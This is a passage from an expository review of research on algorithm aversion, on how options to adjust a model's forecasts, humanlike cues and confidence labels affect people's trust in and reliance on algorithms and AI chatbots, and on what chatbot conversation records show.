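| Move each by up to 5 percentiles | n/a | 71% |
| Move each by up to 2 percentiles | n/a | 68% |

In both studies, people who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors and earned more. They were no better at forecasting than the others, but more of them used the model.

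These effects are large compared with those of names or greetings, but people who couldn't adjust the model had to accept or reject 20 forecasts at once, without seeing any of them. A chatbot user can normally accept one answer and ignore the next, so an option to adjust may matter less. Another group in the first study saw every forecast from the model and could use it however they liked. Their final figures differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for forecasts that people made without seeing the model's. Showing people a forecast before they form their own opinion may therefore overcome much of their reluctance to use it.

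### Some control or a lot of control

The 68% in the table is surprising. Adjustments of up to 2 percentiles could reduce an average error of 17.5 to 15.5 at best, while adjustments of up to 10 could reduce it to 7.5. In the second study, the bonus fell by 10 cents for every 5 percentiles of error, so perfect adjustments were worth about 4 cents under the smaller limit and about 20 cents under the larger one. If people wanted adjustability mainly to correct the model's mistakes, far more of them should have chosen the model when the limit was 10.

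People who chose the model also adjusted its forecasts by less than they were allowed to, on average. The average change was 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but that the amount makes little difference to whether they choose the model.

The data fit this conclusion, but they don't rule out some sensitivity to the size of the limit. With about 200 people per group, a 95% interval for the difference between the 10-percentile and 2-percentile limits runs from about −6 to +12 points. Each participant also saw only one limit, and those allowed two percentiles might have found that stingy if they had known that others got ten. The researchers didn't test limits below 2 percentiles or, apart from unlimited adjustment, above 10.

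### What people think of a model they have adjusted

The third study tested whether people would still want the model after using it and seeing its errors. For a first round of 10 forecasts, the researchers randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or to adjust them freely. Participants then learned how well they had done and chose a method for a second round.

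People who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied with the process than those who couldn't, and those whose adjustments were limited were just as satisfied as those who could adjust freely. People who could make adjustments were also somewhat more confident that the process had worked well, but that difference wasn't significant.

Later, when everyone could choose to use the model unchanged, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it did so, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. The people who had adjusted it also rated the model more highly relative to themselves. Since every group used the same model, being able to adjust it seems to have improved people's opinion of it without improving the model itself.

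Another possible reason is that people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how hard the task was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left these participants with a higher opinion of their own judgment. A cleaner experiment would have had them make practice forecasts and shown them the results.

In the second round, average errors differed a good deal between the methods people chose:

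| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
| --- | --- |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |

Part of these differences may come from the kind of person who chose each method. The first round avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned a method. Adjusting the model didn't improve forecasts in that round. People who adjusted it freely did significantly worse than people who couldn't adjust it, while those with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as people who couldn't.

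### Replications

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using the weather, the time and the type of day. The researchers told participants that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. 51.1% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its predictions, compared with 73.9% when they could change each one by up to 50 bicycles. The 95% interval for this increase is about 9 to 37 percentage points, so its size is uncertain, but its direction matches the original result.

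| | Average error (bicycles) |
| --- | --- |
| Model unchanged, or own predictions | 128.3 |
| Model adjusted by up to 50, or own predictions | 109.5 |
| Model's predictions shown to everyone, free adjustment | 100.0 |

Half the participants also saw graphs of how the model used each piece of information. The graphs had no significant effect on how many chose the model (63.9% with them and 60.2% without), which fits the mixed evidence on whether explanations raise trust. Errors were slightly smaller with the graphs (108.8 against 115.9), but that difference wasn't significant either. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. They also note that participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, so many may not have studied them.

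Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings. Some of the 67 may have been lucky, because each person made only 20 predictions, and random changes would put some people ahead of the model. On average, people who adjusted freely missed by 100 bicycles, 20 more than the error the researchers had quoted for the model.

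Another replication, Cheng and Chouldechova's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2023), only partly confirmed that being able to make adjustments makes people more willing to use a model. Its participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The effect is probably real, since the original team found it repeatedly and Bohlen's team found it with a new task, but the large increases in the first studies may not be typical.

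### Control over the output and control over the model

Cheng and Chouldechova also asked whether people need control over the forecasts themselves. An earlier version of their work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), distinguishes between outcome control (the ability to appeal or change a model's predictions) and process control (a say in how developers build the model).

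People were more willing to use the model when they could choose the algorithm used to train it, but not when they could change its inputs, the facts it takes into account. People with control over both the outcome and the process were no more willing than people with control over just one. This resembles the finding that letting people adjust by 2 percentiles did almost as much as letting them adjust by 10.

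Process control could be a safer way to encourage people to use a good model, because they can't spoil individual forecasts afterwards, though they also can't fix one that is obviously wrong. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, forecasters who choose a model and its settings can be more satisfied and make fewer changes later. Their choices may also improve the forecasts, because they are often good at avoiding the worst model, even if they don't always pick the best.

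In a related experiment in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a game alongside an AI partner. They judged the partner more predictable and effective when they could control its behaviour. Some of this judgment was probably sound, because people can better predict a partner whose behaviour they have set. Control can therefore give users information about what a system will do, even if it gives them none about how good the system is.

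### When the alternative is just as accurate

In all the experiments on choosing a model, people who rejected the model fell back on their own judgment, which was usually worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) removed that disadvantage by having participants choose between recommendations from the statistical model and recommendations from another person. The 292 participants, mostly university students in Switzerland, had the same task of predicting mathematics scores. Sele and Chugunova picked recommendations that differed by at most 2 percentiles and told participants that both sources were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles.

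Participants made a new choice before each block of five students. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could change it by any amount.

| | Recommendation fixed | Recommendation adjustable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error (percentiles) | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in the predictions submitted (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |

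Letting people make small adjustments raised the model's share again, by a significant but much smaller 7 points. It also made them more confident in predictions that were slightly less accurate. They got no feedback during the task, so they couldn't tell that their changes weren't helping.

Even without adjustability, two thirds preferred the model to an equally accurate person, which is hard to explain if people generally dislike algorithms. A supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues with 2,014 people also found more willingness to rely on an algorithm than on another person. Participants could rely on themselves or on another source that supposedly missed by 17.5 percentiles. When they couldn't adjust the source's forecasts, 46% chose it if it was an algorithm, but only 21% if it was an earlier participant. When they could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the shares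 rose to 69% and 41%. People who turn down an algorithm may often prefer their own judgment, and adjustability seems to make them more willing to accept help from either an algorithm or another person.

Adjustability would be most useful if people left good recommendations alone and corrected bad ones. Sele and Chugunova tested whether people do this by looking at the worst quarter of the recommendations, which missed by at least 26 percentiles. Participants accepted 40% of these unchanged, compared with 36% of the rest, so their acceptance gap was slightly negative. When they did make changes, they adjusted the worst recommendations by less (9.6 percentiles, against 11.3 for the rest).

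The participants did fail as an emergency brake, as Sele and Chugunova conclude, but they had very little to go on because they saw only the nine facts the model used. If a student with an ordinary profile did exceptionally well, neither the model nor anyone reading the profile would predict the score. A doctor who can examine a patient, or a manager who has just heard that a supplier has gone bankrupt, is better placed to notice a mistake.

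The result still matters for regulation, because European law relies heavily on people who can step in. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. When participants were asked whether a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Human oversight can have other purposes, such as making someone accountable, but if it is meant to catch errors, the person needs information that the system lacks.

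### Adoption and adjustment

These results fit together once one separates two effects of adjustability. It changes how many people adopt the model, and it changes the forecasts of those who do. Write A for the share who adopt the model when they can't adjust it and A′ for the share who adopt it when they can. Let M be the model's average error, U the average error of the alternative, and d the error that adjustments add to the model's forecasts. If these averages don't depend on who adopts the model, then

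change in average error = A′·d − (A′ − A)·(U − M)

The first term is the damage from users' adjustments, or the benefit if d is negative. Other cues have no equivalent term. The second term is the gain from adoption, which exists only if the model is better than the alternative.

Sele and Chugunova's participants had to use one of two equally accurate sources, so choosing one over the other could not improve accuracy. Their adjustments raised average error by 0.6 percentiles.

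In the task as Dietvorst and colleagues ran it, the alternative was much worse. The error for people's own forecasts in the third study was 24.5, and for the unchanged model 18.2, so each person who switched to the model gained about 6.3 percentiles. In the second study, a 10-percentile limit raised adoption from 47% to 71%. If adjustments had done the same 0.6 percentiles of damage, the change would have been

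0.71 × 0.6 − 0.24 × 6.3 = −1.1

so average error would have fallen by about 1.1 percentiles. Adjustments would have had to add more than 2.1 percentiles to cancel the gain from adoption. These figures combine different experiments and ignore differences between people who chose different methods, but they show how the same habit of adjusting can go with better decisions in one setting and slightly worse ones in the other.

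In the second study, many more people adopted the model with a limit of 10, yet the group's forecasts weren't significantly closer to the model's than those of the group that couldn't adjust. The formula also explains this result, because people who adopted the model then moved their forecasts away from it, which offset part of the effect of higher adoption. With limits of 5 and 2, the forecasts were significantly closer.

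Small adjustments to a forecast do little harm even when people have no idea which way to move it. Suppose a forecast is 15 percentiles too low and someone moves it by 10 in a random direction. It ends up either 5 or 25 percentiles off, so the average error is still 15. If the forecast was only 4 too low, the same move leaves it 6 or 14 off, and the average error rises to 10. Random adjustments therefore add error on average only when they are larger than the original error. If the model typically misses by 17.5 percentiles, very few of its forecasts are off by less than 2, so adjustments limited to 2 percentiles add little error on average.

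A tight limit restricts the damage users can do, even if every adjustment goes the wrong way. People with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles, so their average error could have risen by no more than that. At 68% adoption, this comes to about 0.9 percentiles across the group, less than the 1.3 percentiles the group would have gained from adoption. When a model is clearly better than its users, allowing small adjustments is therefore a way to get people to use it with little loss of accuracy.

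### A model worse than its users

None of this shows that adjustability helps people rely on models when they should, because Dietvorst, Bohlen, and Sele and Chugunova all used models at least as accurate as the typical alternative.

Researchers could use a crossed design to test whether adjustability makes people adopt bad models as readily as good ones. They would give some people a model that is more accurate than they are and others a model that is less accurate, let half of each group make adjustments, and record how many people adopt the model and how accurate the final forecasts are. If adjustability raised adoption only of the better model, people would be responding to the offer of control with some judgment. To measure the effect of the adjustments themselves, the researchers should also randomly assign some people to each method, as in the first round of Dietvorst's third study.

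If the earlier figures were swapped, users would miss by 18.2 percentiles and the model by 24.5. If a 2-percentile limit on adjustments again raised adoption from 47% to 68%, the extra adopters would add about 1.3 percentiles to the group's average error. To offset this, almost every adopter would have to use the full 2 percentiles in the right direction every time. A limit of 10 would give better-informed users more room to correct the forecasts, although it would also let users do more damage to a good model's forecasts.

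The experiment with earlier participants' forecasts comes closest to such a test. It shows that people are more likely to use a source few would otherwise choose when they can adjust its forecasts. But the researchers described that source as exactly as accurate as the algorithm, and its stated error of 17.5 percentiles was smaller than most people's own error, so choosing it was usually sensible. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people might refuse a much less accurate model even if they could adjust it.

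### Overrides at work

Evidence on adoption in workplaces is mostly anecdotal. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, the two researchers describe schools that received a model as advice and could depart from it freely. Staff were sceptical at first but eventually used the model almost unchanged. They may have learned that it was good, or they may have stopped checking, and the anecdote isn't enough to tell which.

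*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence on what happens when employees change a model's output. It reports two field experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, where an algorithm sets discounts for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in one part of the range can override it with a bigger discount, but that discount has to be the same in every country. The managers may know about a new trend that the algorithm hasn't picked up, but their single discount can't reflect differences between countries, which the algorithm can take into account.

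The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only overrides that the company's own software ranked in the bottom half, by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. The company secretly blocked some of these overrides, chosen at random. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but it raised profit by 237%. (The percentage is probably so high because the products were earning little to begin with.)

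A second experiment, with about 650,000 products in eight countries, blocked managers' price overrides regardless of their quality. On the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit didn't change significantly. But blocking the overrides that the software ranked in the top half did reduce profit, while blocking the others had no significant effect.

Because the algorithm priced everything by default, these experiments provide little evidence about whether overrides make people more willing to adopt it. They isolate the effect of adjustment and show that it can be positive when people have information the model lacks. They also suggest that, instead of limiting the size of changes, a company can block those it predicts are likely to be harmful and allow large ones that look promising. Huelden and colleagues recommend this approach, although a filter built on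 the model's own forecasts could also stop a manager from correcting a mistake in those forecasts.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that merchants at a car parts retailer significantly reduced profitability overall when they overrode a data-driven tool's decisions. They did worse than the tool on products with mature or declining sales but better on products whose sales were still growing, likely because the tool had less sales history to learn from for newer products. A limit on overrides tight enough to prevent the merchants' mistakes on older products would also have prevented their improvements on newer ones.

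## How strong the effects are and whether they last

The result of any one experiment depends on its task, its participants and chance. A meta-analysis pools many studies to estimate the average effect and how much it varies. The meta-analyses most relevant to cues that add no evidence of accuracy are about humanlike design.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised difference, written d:

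d = (average with the cue − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If trust ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a voice raises the average by 0.3 points, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* uses these labels. When d is 0.2, a randomly chosen person who saw the cue scores higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the cue has no effect. When d is 0.5, this rises to 64%.

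The threshold model from signal detection theory can turn the effect size d into an acceptance rate. In this model, users' readiness to accept an answer follows a normal curve, users above a threshold accept it, and the cue raises everyone's readiness by d standard deviations.

| Acceptance without the cue | Cue with d = 0.2 | Cue with d = 0.5 | Cue with d = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 26% | 37% | 48% |
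| 50% | 58% | 69% | 79% |
| 80% | 85% | 91% | 95% |

So a "small" effect can mean eight more acceptances in every 100, which is a lot for a cue as simple as a greeting. But the table assumes that the cue shifts people's readiness to accept by that amount. A cue that raises a trust rating by 0.5 standard deviations will usually change acceptance much less, because trust ratings predict behaviour only weakly.

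### What the meta-analyses find

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) pooled 78 studies of humanlike robots, with about 6,000 participants. According to *Talking body*, they found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses to robots, including their trust. *Talking body* also describes a meta-analysis that found a positive effect on trust across 108 samples and about 11,000 people, covering robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. Giving a chatbot a name probably has a smaller effect than the one found for robots, because a robot's face and body give people more to respond to.

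Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined 592 results from 120 studies of trust in AI. The results are correlations, adjusted for measurement error. In the table, the confidence interval shows how precisely the average correlation is estimated. The last column shows how much the correlation varies across settings, as a range that should cover the middle 80% of them.

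| What goes with trust in an AI | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Middle 80% of settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing it as humanlike | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Its performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.56 |
| Quality of its information | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 | 0.04 to 0.70 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| Seeing it as able | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.85 |
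| Seeing it as benevolent | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.40 |

On average, trust in an AI correlates about as strongly with how humanlike people find it as with how well it performs. But the average is a poor guide to any particular product, because the correlation with humanlikeness should be zero or negative in about one setting in ten and above 0.64 in another one in ten. It may vary partly because people respond to an automated agent as part person and part machine. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) reach this view in a meta-analysis of customers' responses, and find that some circumstances make the machine side more noticeable.

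A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to a d of about 0.68 between two groups of equal size, but it would be a mistake to expect adding a face or a name to raise trust that much. Yu defines humanlikeness as people's perception that an AI has human qualities, and this perception can be associated with trust for reasons other than the cues. In Reani's investment chatbot experiment, perceived humanlikeness and trust were associated even though none of the humanlike cues significantly changed trust. The type of study also matters. In Yu's results, performance had a correlation of 0.36 with trust in correlational studies but only 0.15 in experiments.

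Experiments that vary humanlike features directly provide weaker evidence that these features raise trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review from 2026, describes four such experiments with mixed results. A mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance didn't change trusting behaviour, and humanlike explanations didn't raise trust more than other explanations did. Describing the adviser as human affected whether people took its advice only after the researchers controlled for perceived competence. A fifth study, of people who already used a virtual assistant, found that those who saw it as more humanlike also trusted its integrity more. The five studies averaged 197 participants. With that many people split between two versions, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (d = 0.4), so it could easily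 miss a small effect.

Comparisons between machines and real people also cast doubt on whether seeming human generally raises trust by much. In the meta-analysis comparing responses to artificial agents and to other people, participants found agents less competent, likeable and socially present than human partners, but generally trusted them about as much. If people don't trust a real human much more than a machine, giving the machine a human name probably won't raise trust much. However, people may expect machines to be more dependable than humans at some tasks, which could hide a benefit of seeming human.

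### Publication bias

Researchers are less likely to publish studies that find nothing, which can inflate the average effect. Yu plotted the studies' results against their precision, since missing null results would make the plot lopsided. The plot was not significantly lopsided (p = 0.086), and Yu's estimate of the number of missing studies was zero. (The thesis reports a test statistic of −0.17, which doesn't match that p-value, so one of them is probably a misprint.) Yu also calculated that it would take about 1.37 million unpublished null results to make the overall average non-significant, and concludes that publication bias is unlikely to be a problem.

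I would be misleading to treat these tests as a clean bill of health for the result on humanlikeness.

Those tests pool correlations between trust and many different factors, from a system's performance to a user's age, so they can't show whether null results on humanlike design in particular are missing. Yu also left out 67 articles whose statistics were missing or couldn't be converted into correlations. Researchers often report non-significant results in less detail, so the excluded articles may have contained a higher share of such results than the included ones.

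The literature search ended in April 2023, so most of the studies predate the chatbots that people use now.

### Attitudes and behaviour

In Yu's data, people's stated trust in an AI had a correlation of only 0.26 with behaviour such as following its suggestions. Differences in stated trust therefore account for about 7% of the variation in behaviour, close to the 5.8% in the experiment with dermatologists. Performance also correlated less with behaviour (0.14) than with attitudes (0.28). Older people reported slightly less trust than younger people but showed more of it in their behaviour. In Yu's formal tests, the type of measure made no significant difference overall, so these contrasts are only suggestive.

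A rough calculation shows how much smaller a cue's effect on behaviour can be than its effect on impressions. Reani's fully humanlike chatbot seemed about 0.35 standard deviations more human than the machinelike one. If Yu's correlations were entirely causal and humanness affected reliance only through trust, that difference would raise trust by 0.11 standard deviations (0.35 × 0.32) and reliance by 0.03 (0.11 × 0.26). Acceptance would then rise from 50% to about 51%. A cue that affects behaviour directly, without changing what people say about trust, could have a larger effect.

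Trust also correlated negatively with task performance (−0.38), but this figure comes from only two articles. In both, people who trusted the AI more made more mistakes, apparently because they followed its wrong suggestions. With a more accurate AI, people who trusted it more might have performed better than those who trusted it less.

### Why the effects can't simply be ranked

Three results from earlier experiments show the problem with converting every effect to d and ranking the cues by strength.

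| Cue | What the researchers measured | Result | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option to adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles | Choosing a model for 20 forecasts at once | 47% to 71% | 0.63 |
| Name, gender and voice for a self-driving car | Trust score from a questionnaire and calmness in a crash | Higher trust | 0.48 |
| First-person hedges | Agreeing with a search engine's answers, one by one | 80.9% to 74.8% | −0.21 |

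Dietvorst's participants made one choice about 20 unseen forecasts, while people reading hedged answers could judge each one separately. The drivers didn't accept or reject any answers. So the larger d for adjustability doesn't mean that an option to adjust would change agreement with a chatbot's answers three times as much as a hedge does.

The same behaviour can give different values of d, depending on how researchers calculate it. Suppose a cue raises acceptance from 50% to 55%, and each person judges eight answers. Treating each answer as a separate decision gives a d of about 0.13. A researcher could instead calculate each person's acceptance rate and divide the five-point difference by the standard deviation of those rates. If people differ only by chance, that standard deviation is about 18 points, and d is 0.28.

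Ranking cues makes more sense within one experiment than across several. Reani's team could compare a name, a photograph and a friendly style because participants from the same pool rated them on the same scale. To compare adjustability with a human name, researchers would need to test both on the same task and count how many right and wrong answers people accept.

### What happens after users see mistakes

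Most of these experiments measure a first encounter that lasts minutes. Someone who keeps using a system will see some of its errors, and the cue's effect may then fade if it only raised their initial estimate of the system's accuracy. The effect may last longer if the cue also makes them slower to lower that estimate when they see errors.

A simple model of learning separates the two. Give the starting estimate a weight, as if it came from that many earlier answers:

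new estimate = (starting estimate × weight + right answers seen) / (weight + answers seen)

The table shows what three users would conclude about a system that is right half the time.

| | Starting estimate | Weight | After 10 answers | After 100 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cue | 60% | 10 | 55% | 51% |
| Cue raises the starting estimate | 80% | 10 | 65% | 53% |
| Cue also slows learning | 80% | 40 | 74% | 59% |

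A cue that only raises users' expectations loses nearly all of its effect as they gain experience with the system, but if it also slows their learning, some of the effect remains after 100 answers.

de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, tested whether humanlike agents hold on to trust as their advice gets worse. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better for the more humanlike agents, especially when participants were more uncertain. The researchers call this trust resilience, and it fits the research on algorithm aversion.

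Resilient trust is useful when a good system makes a rare mistake and users would otherwise abandon it. But in these experiments the advice was getting worse, so people who kept trusting the humanlike agents were slower to respond to good evidence. De Visser and colleagues also found that the differences between agents largely disappeared when the agents tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, so how a system behaves after a mistake may matter more for trust than whether it has a face.

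A replication casts doubt on the effect. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. They guessed alone, saw the agent's recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. Each agent's accuracy fell in steps from 100% to 0%. Trust declined differently across agents, but there was little evidence of resilience in any of them. The sample was small, but each person worked with all four agents, which makes comparisons between agents more precise. De Visser's team also found that uncertainty strengthened the effect, and an agent that is always wrong leaves less room for uncertainty.

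The effect of a voice on trust may last longer than the effect of appearance. *Talking body* describes a study in which a "smiling voice" increased trust and sustained it despite evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. According to research summarised in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, a chatbot that acts as a friend gains emotional trust quickly, while one that acts as a servant earns behavioural trust more slowly, by consistently showing competence. If so, a ten-minute experiment could favour the friend even if users would trust the servant more after a month.

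Very poor performance can overwhelm a cue, as ELIZA's did with the caring description.

### How much people respond to an error rate

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors change what people will pay to use an AI. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five, and they saw a summary of its results. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if their bid was at least as high, which gave them a reason to bid what they thought using the tool was worth.

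| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected earnings if the failure rate continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants bid less for tools that made more errors, but bids fell by only 6 cents while expected earnings fell by 20 cents. They undervalued the best tool most. Some caution was sensible, because ten examples are not many and participants had to write the prompts themselves. Still, they responded to a clear record of accuracy much less than a simple calculation would suggest, so other factors could also have influenced their bids.

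The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, because a person who can draw a complicated diagram can usually draw a simple one. Average bids were $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Task difficulty did affect questionnaire answers about how useful participants expected AI to be (p = 0.036 in a one-sided test), so here too attitudes and behaviour diverged. The tool had no humanlike name or manner, so the experiment can't show whether such cues make people react less strongly to errors.

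Knowing how accurate a system is doesn't always cancel the effect of a cue. Participants in Dietvorst's study were more likely to use a model if they could adjust it, even though they knew its average error. To test a chatbot's name or medical title in a similar way, researchers could display its true accuracy beside the name or title, let people see some right and wrong answers, and check whether the cue still changed which answers they accepted.

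### Confidence labels compared with the truth

For comparison, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested cues meant to carry evidence of accuracy. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. The screenshot had either no indicator or one of five designs, which used confidence labels, percentages, source icons or a combination of sources and confident or cautious wording. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was correct, and rated it again.

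Before participants learned the truth, no indicator design produced significantly different trust from showing no indicator. Labels and source icons earned significantly more trust than percentages, but the differences were small (d between 0.13 and 0.16).

High and low confidence appeared on both right and wrong answers, so the confidence level was no evidence of accuracy in this experiment. It still affected participants' ratings of accuracy as much as whether the answer was right. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 out of 5 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. The averages were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones.

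Learning whether the chatbot's answer was right affected trust far more than the indicators did. Participants then trusted chatbots that had answered correctly much more than those that had answered incorrectly (d = 1.94). The indicators no longer had a significant effect, although that doesn't prove they had none. This is unsurprising, since people don't need a confidence label on an answer they know is wrong. Outside an experiment, however, people often never learn whether an answer was right.

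Overall, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). As in the capitals game, sounding too sure later worked against the system. Warren and colleagues measured ratings of a single screenshot, so they can't show whether people would reject the chatbot's next answer.

Better calibration might not be enough to make confidence labels useful, because people disagree about what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight AI users, some thought it meant the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant how much of the answer was right or how faithful it was to a source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

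### What people do in real conversations

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, also by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verified a chatbot's answers at least some of the time, though not always. Records of real conversations show part of what people actually do. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers and the messages that users sent next. They used a language model to sort replies to checkable claims or recommendations into three groups:

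- accepting: the user moves on without visibly questioning the answer
- checking: the user asks for evidence or confirmation
- challenging: the user disputes the answer or offers a correction

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers and accepted the rest. Appeals to research, experts or another outside authority appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% of the answers contained a written web address. Some links that users saw may be missing from the records. Even so, the answers often appealed to a source without giving users an obvious way to inspect it.

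Users tended to check and challenge answers more when the chatbot made these appeals to authority or expressed uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty were slightly more closely linked to checking than to challenging. The result for appeals to authority seems to conflict with the experiment in which citations raised trust, but chatbots may mention experts mostly when answering questions that users would dispute anyway. Biswas and Lin controlled for topic, answer length and model, but they didn't assign the cues at random, so the records can't show that a cue caused the reply.

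Users who had just questioned an answer were more likely to question the next one, but much of this pattern arose because some conversations contained far more questioning than others. Questioning one answer may therefore do little to make a user more careful with the next.

Conversation records show what people type, which may differ from what they believe or do. Someone who never believed an answer, or who opened a source and found that the chatbot was wrong, would count as accepting the answer if they moved on to another question. The records also leave out answers that received no reply, including ones that users acted on immediately and ones that made them give up on the chatbot. The records don't show whether the answers were right, so they can't be used to calculate how often people accept right answers or how often they accept wrong ones. A chatbot company could fill some of these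 gaps by randomly varying a cue, having experts grade a sample of answers, and asking users later what they did with the advice.

Asking the chatbot to confirm its answer doesn't necessarily protect users. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false claims in a chatbot's answers while 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. A browser extension logged their clicks, typing, scrolling and copying, and the researchers compared these actions with how many of the false claims ended up in each person's work.

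People who avoided the errors tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those who relied too much on the chatbot skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to its answers. Some hesitated and asked follow-up questions, which would look like healthy checking in a conversation record, but they accepted the false claims anyway.

These habits were signs of overreliance in a controlled study where participants were told to use the chatbot and had too little time to manage easily without it. Copying a whole answer can be efficient when the answer is right. Liu and colleagues scored participants only on the planted errors, so people with these habits might also have accepted more of the chatbot's correct claims.
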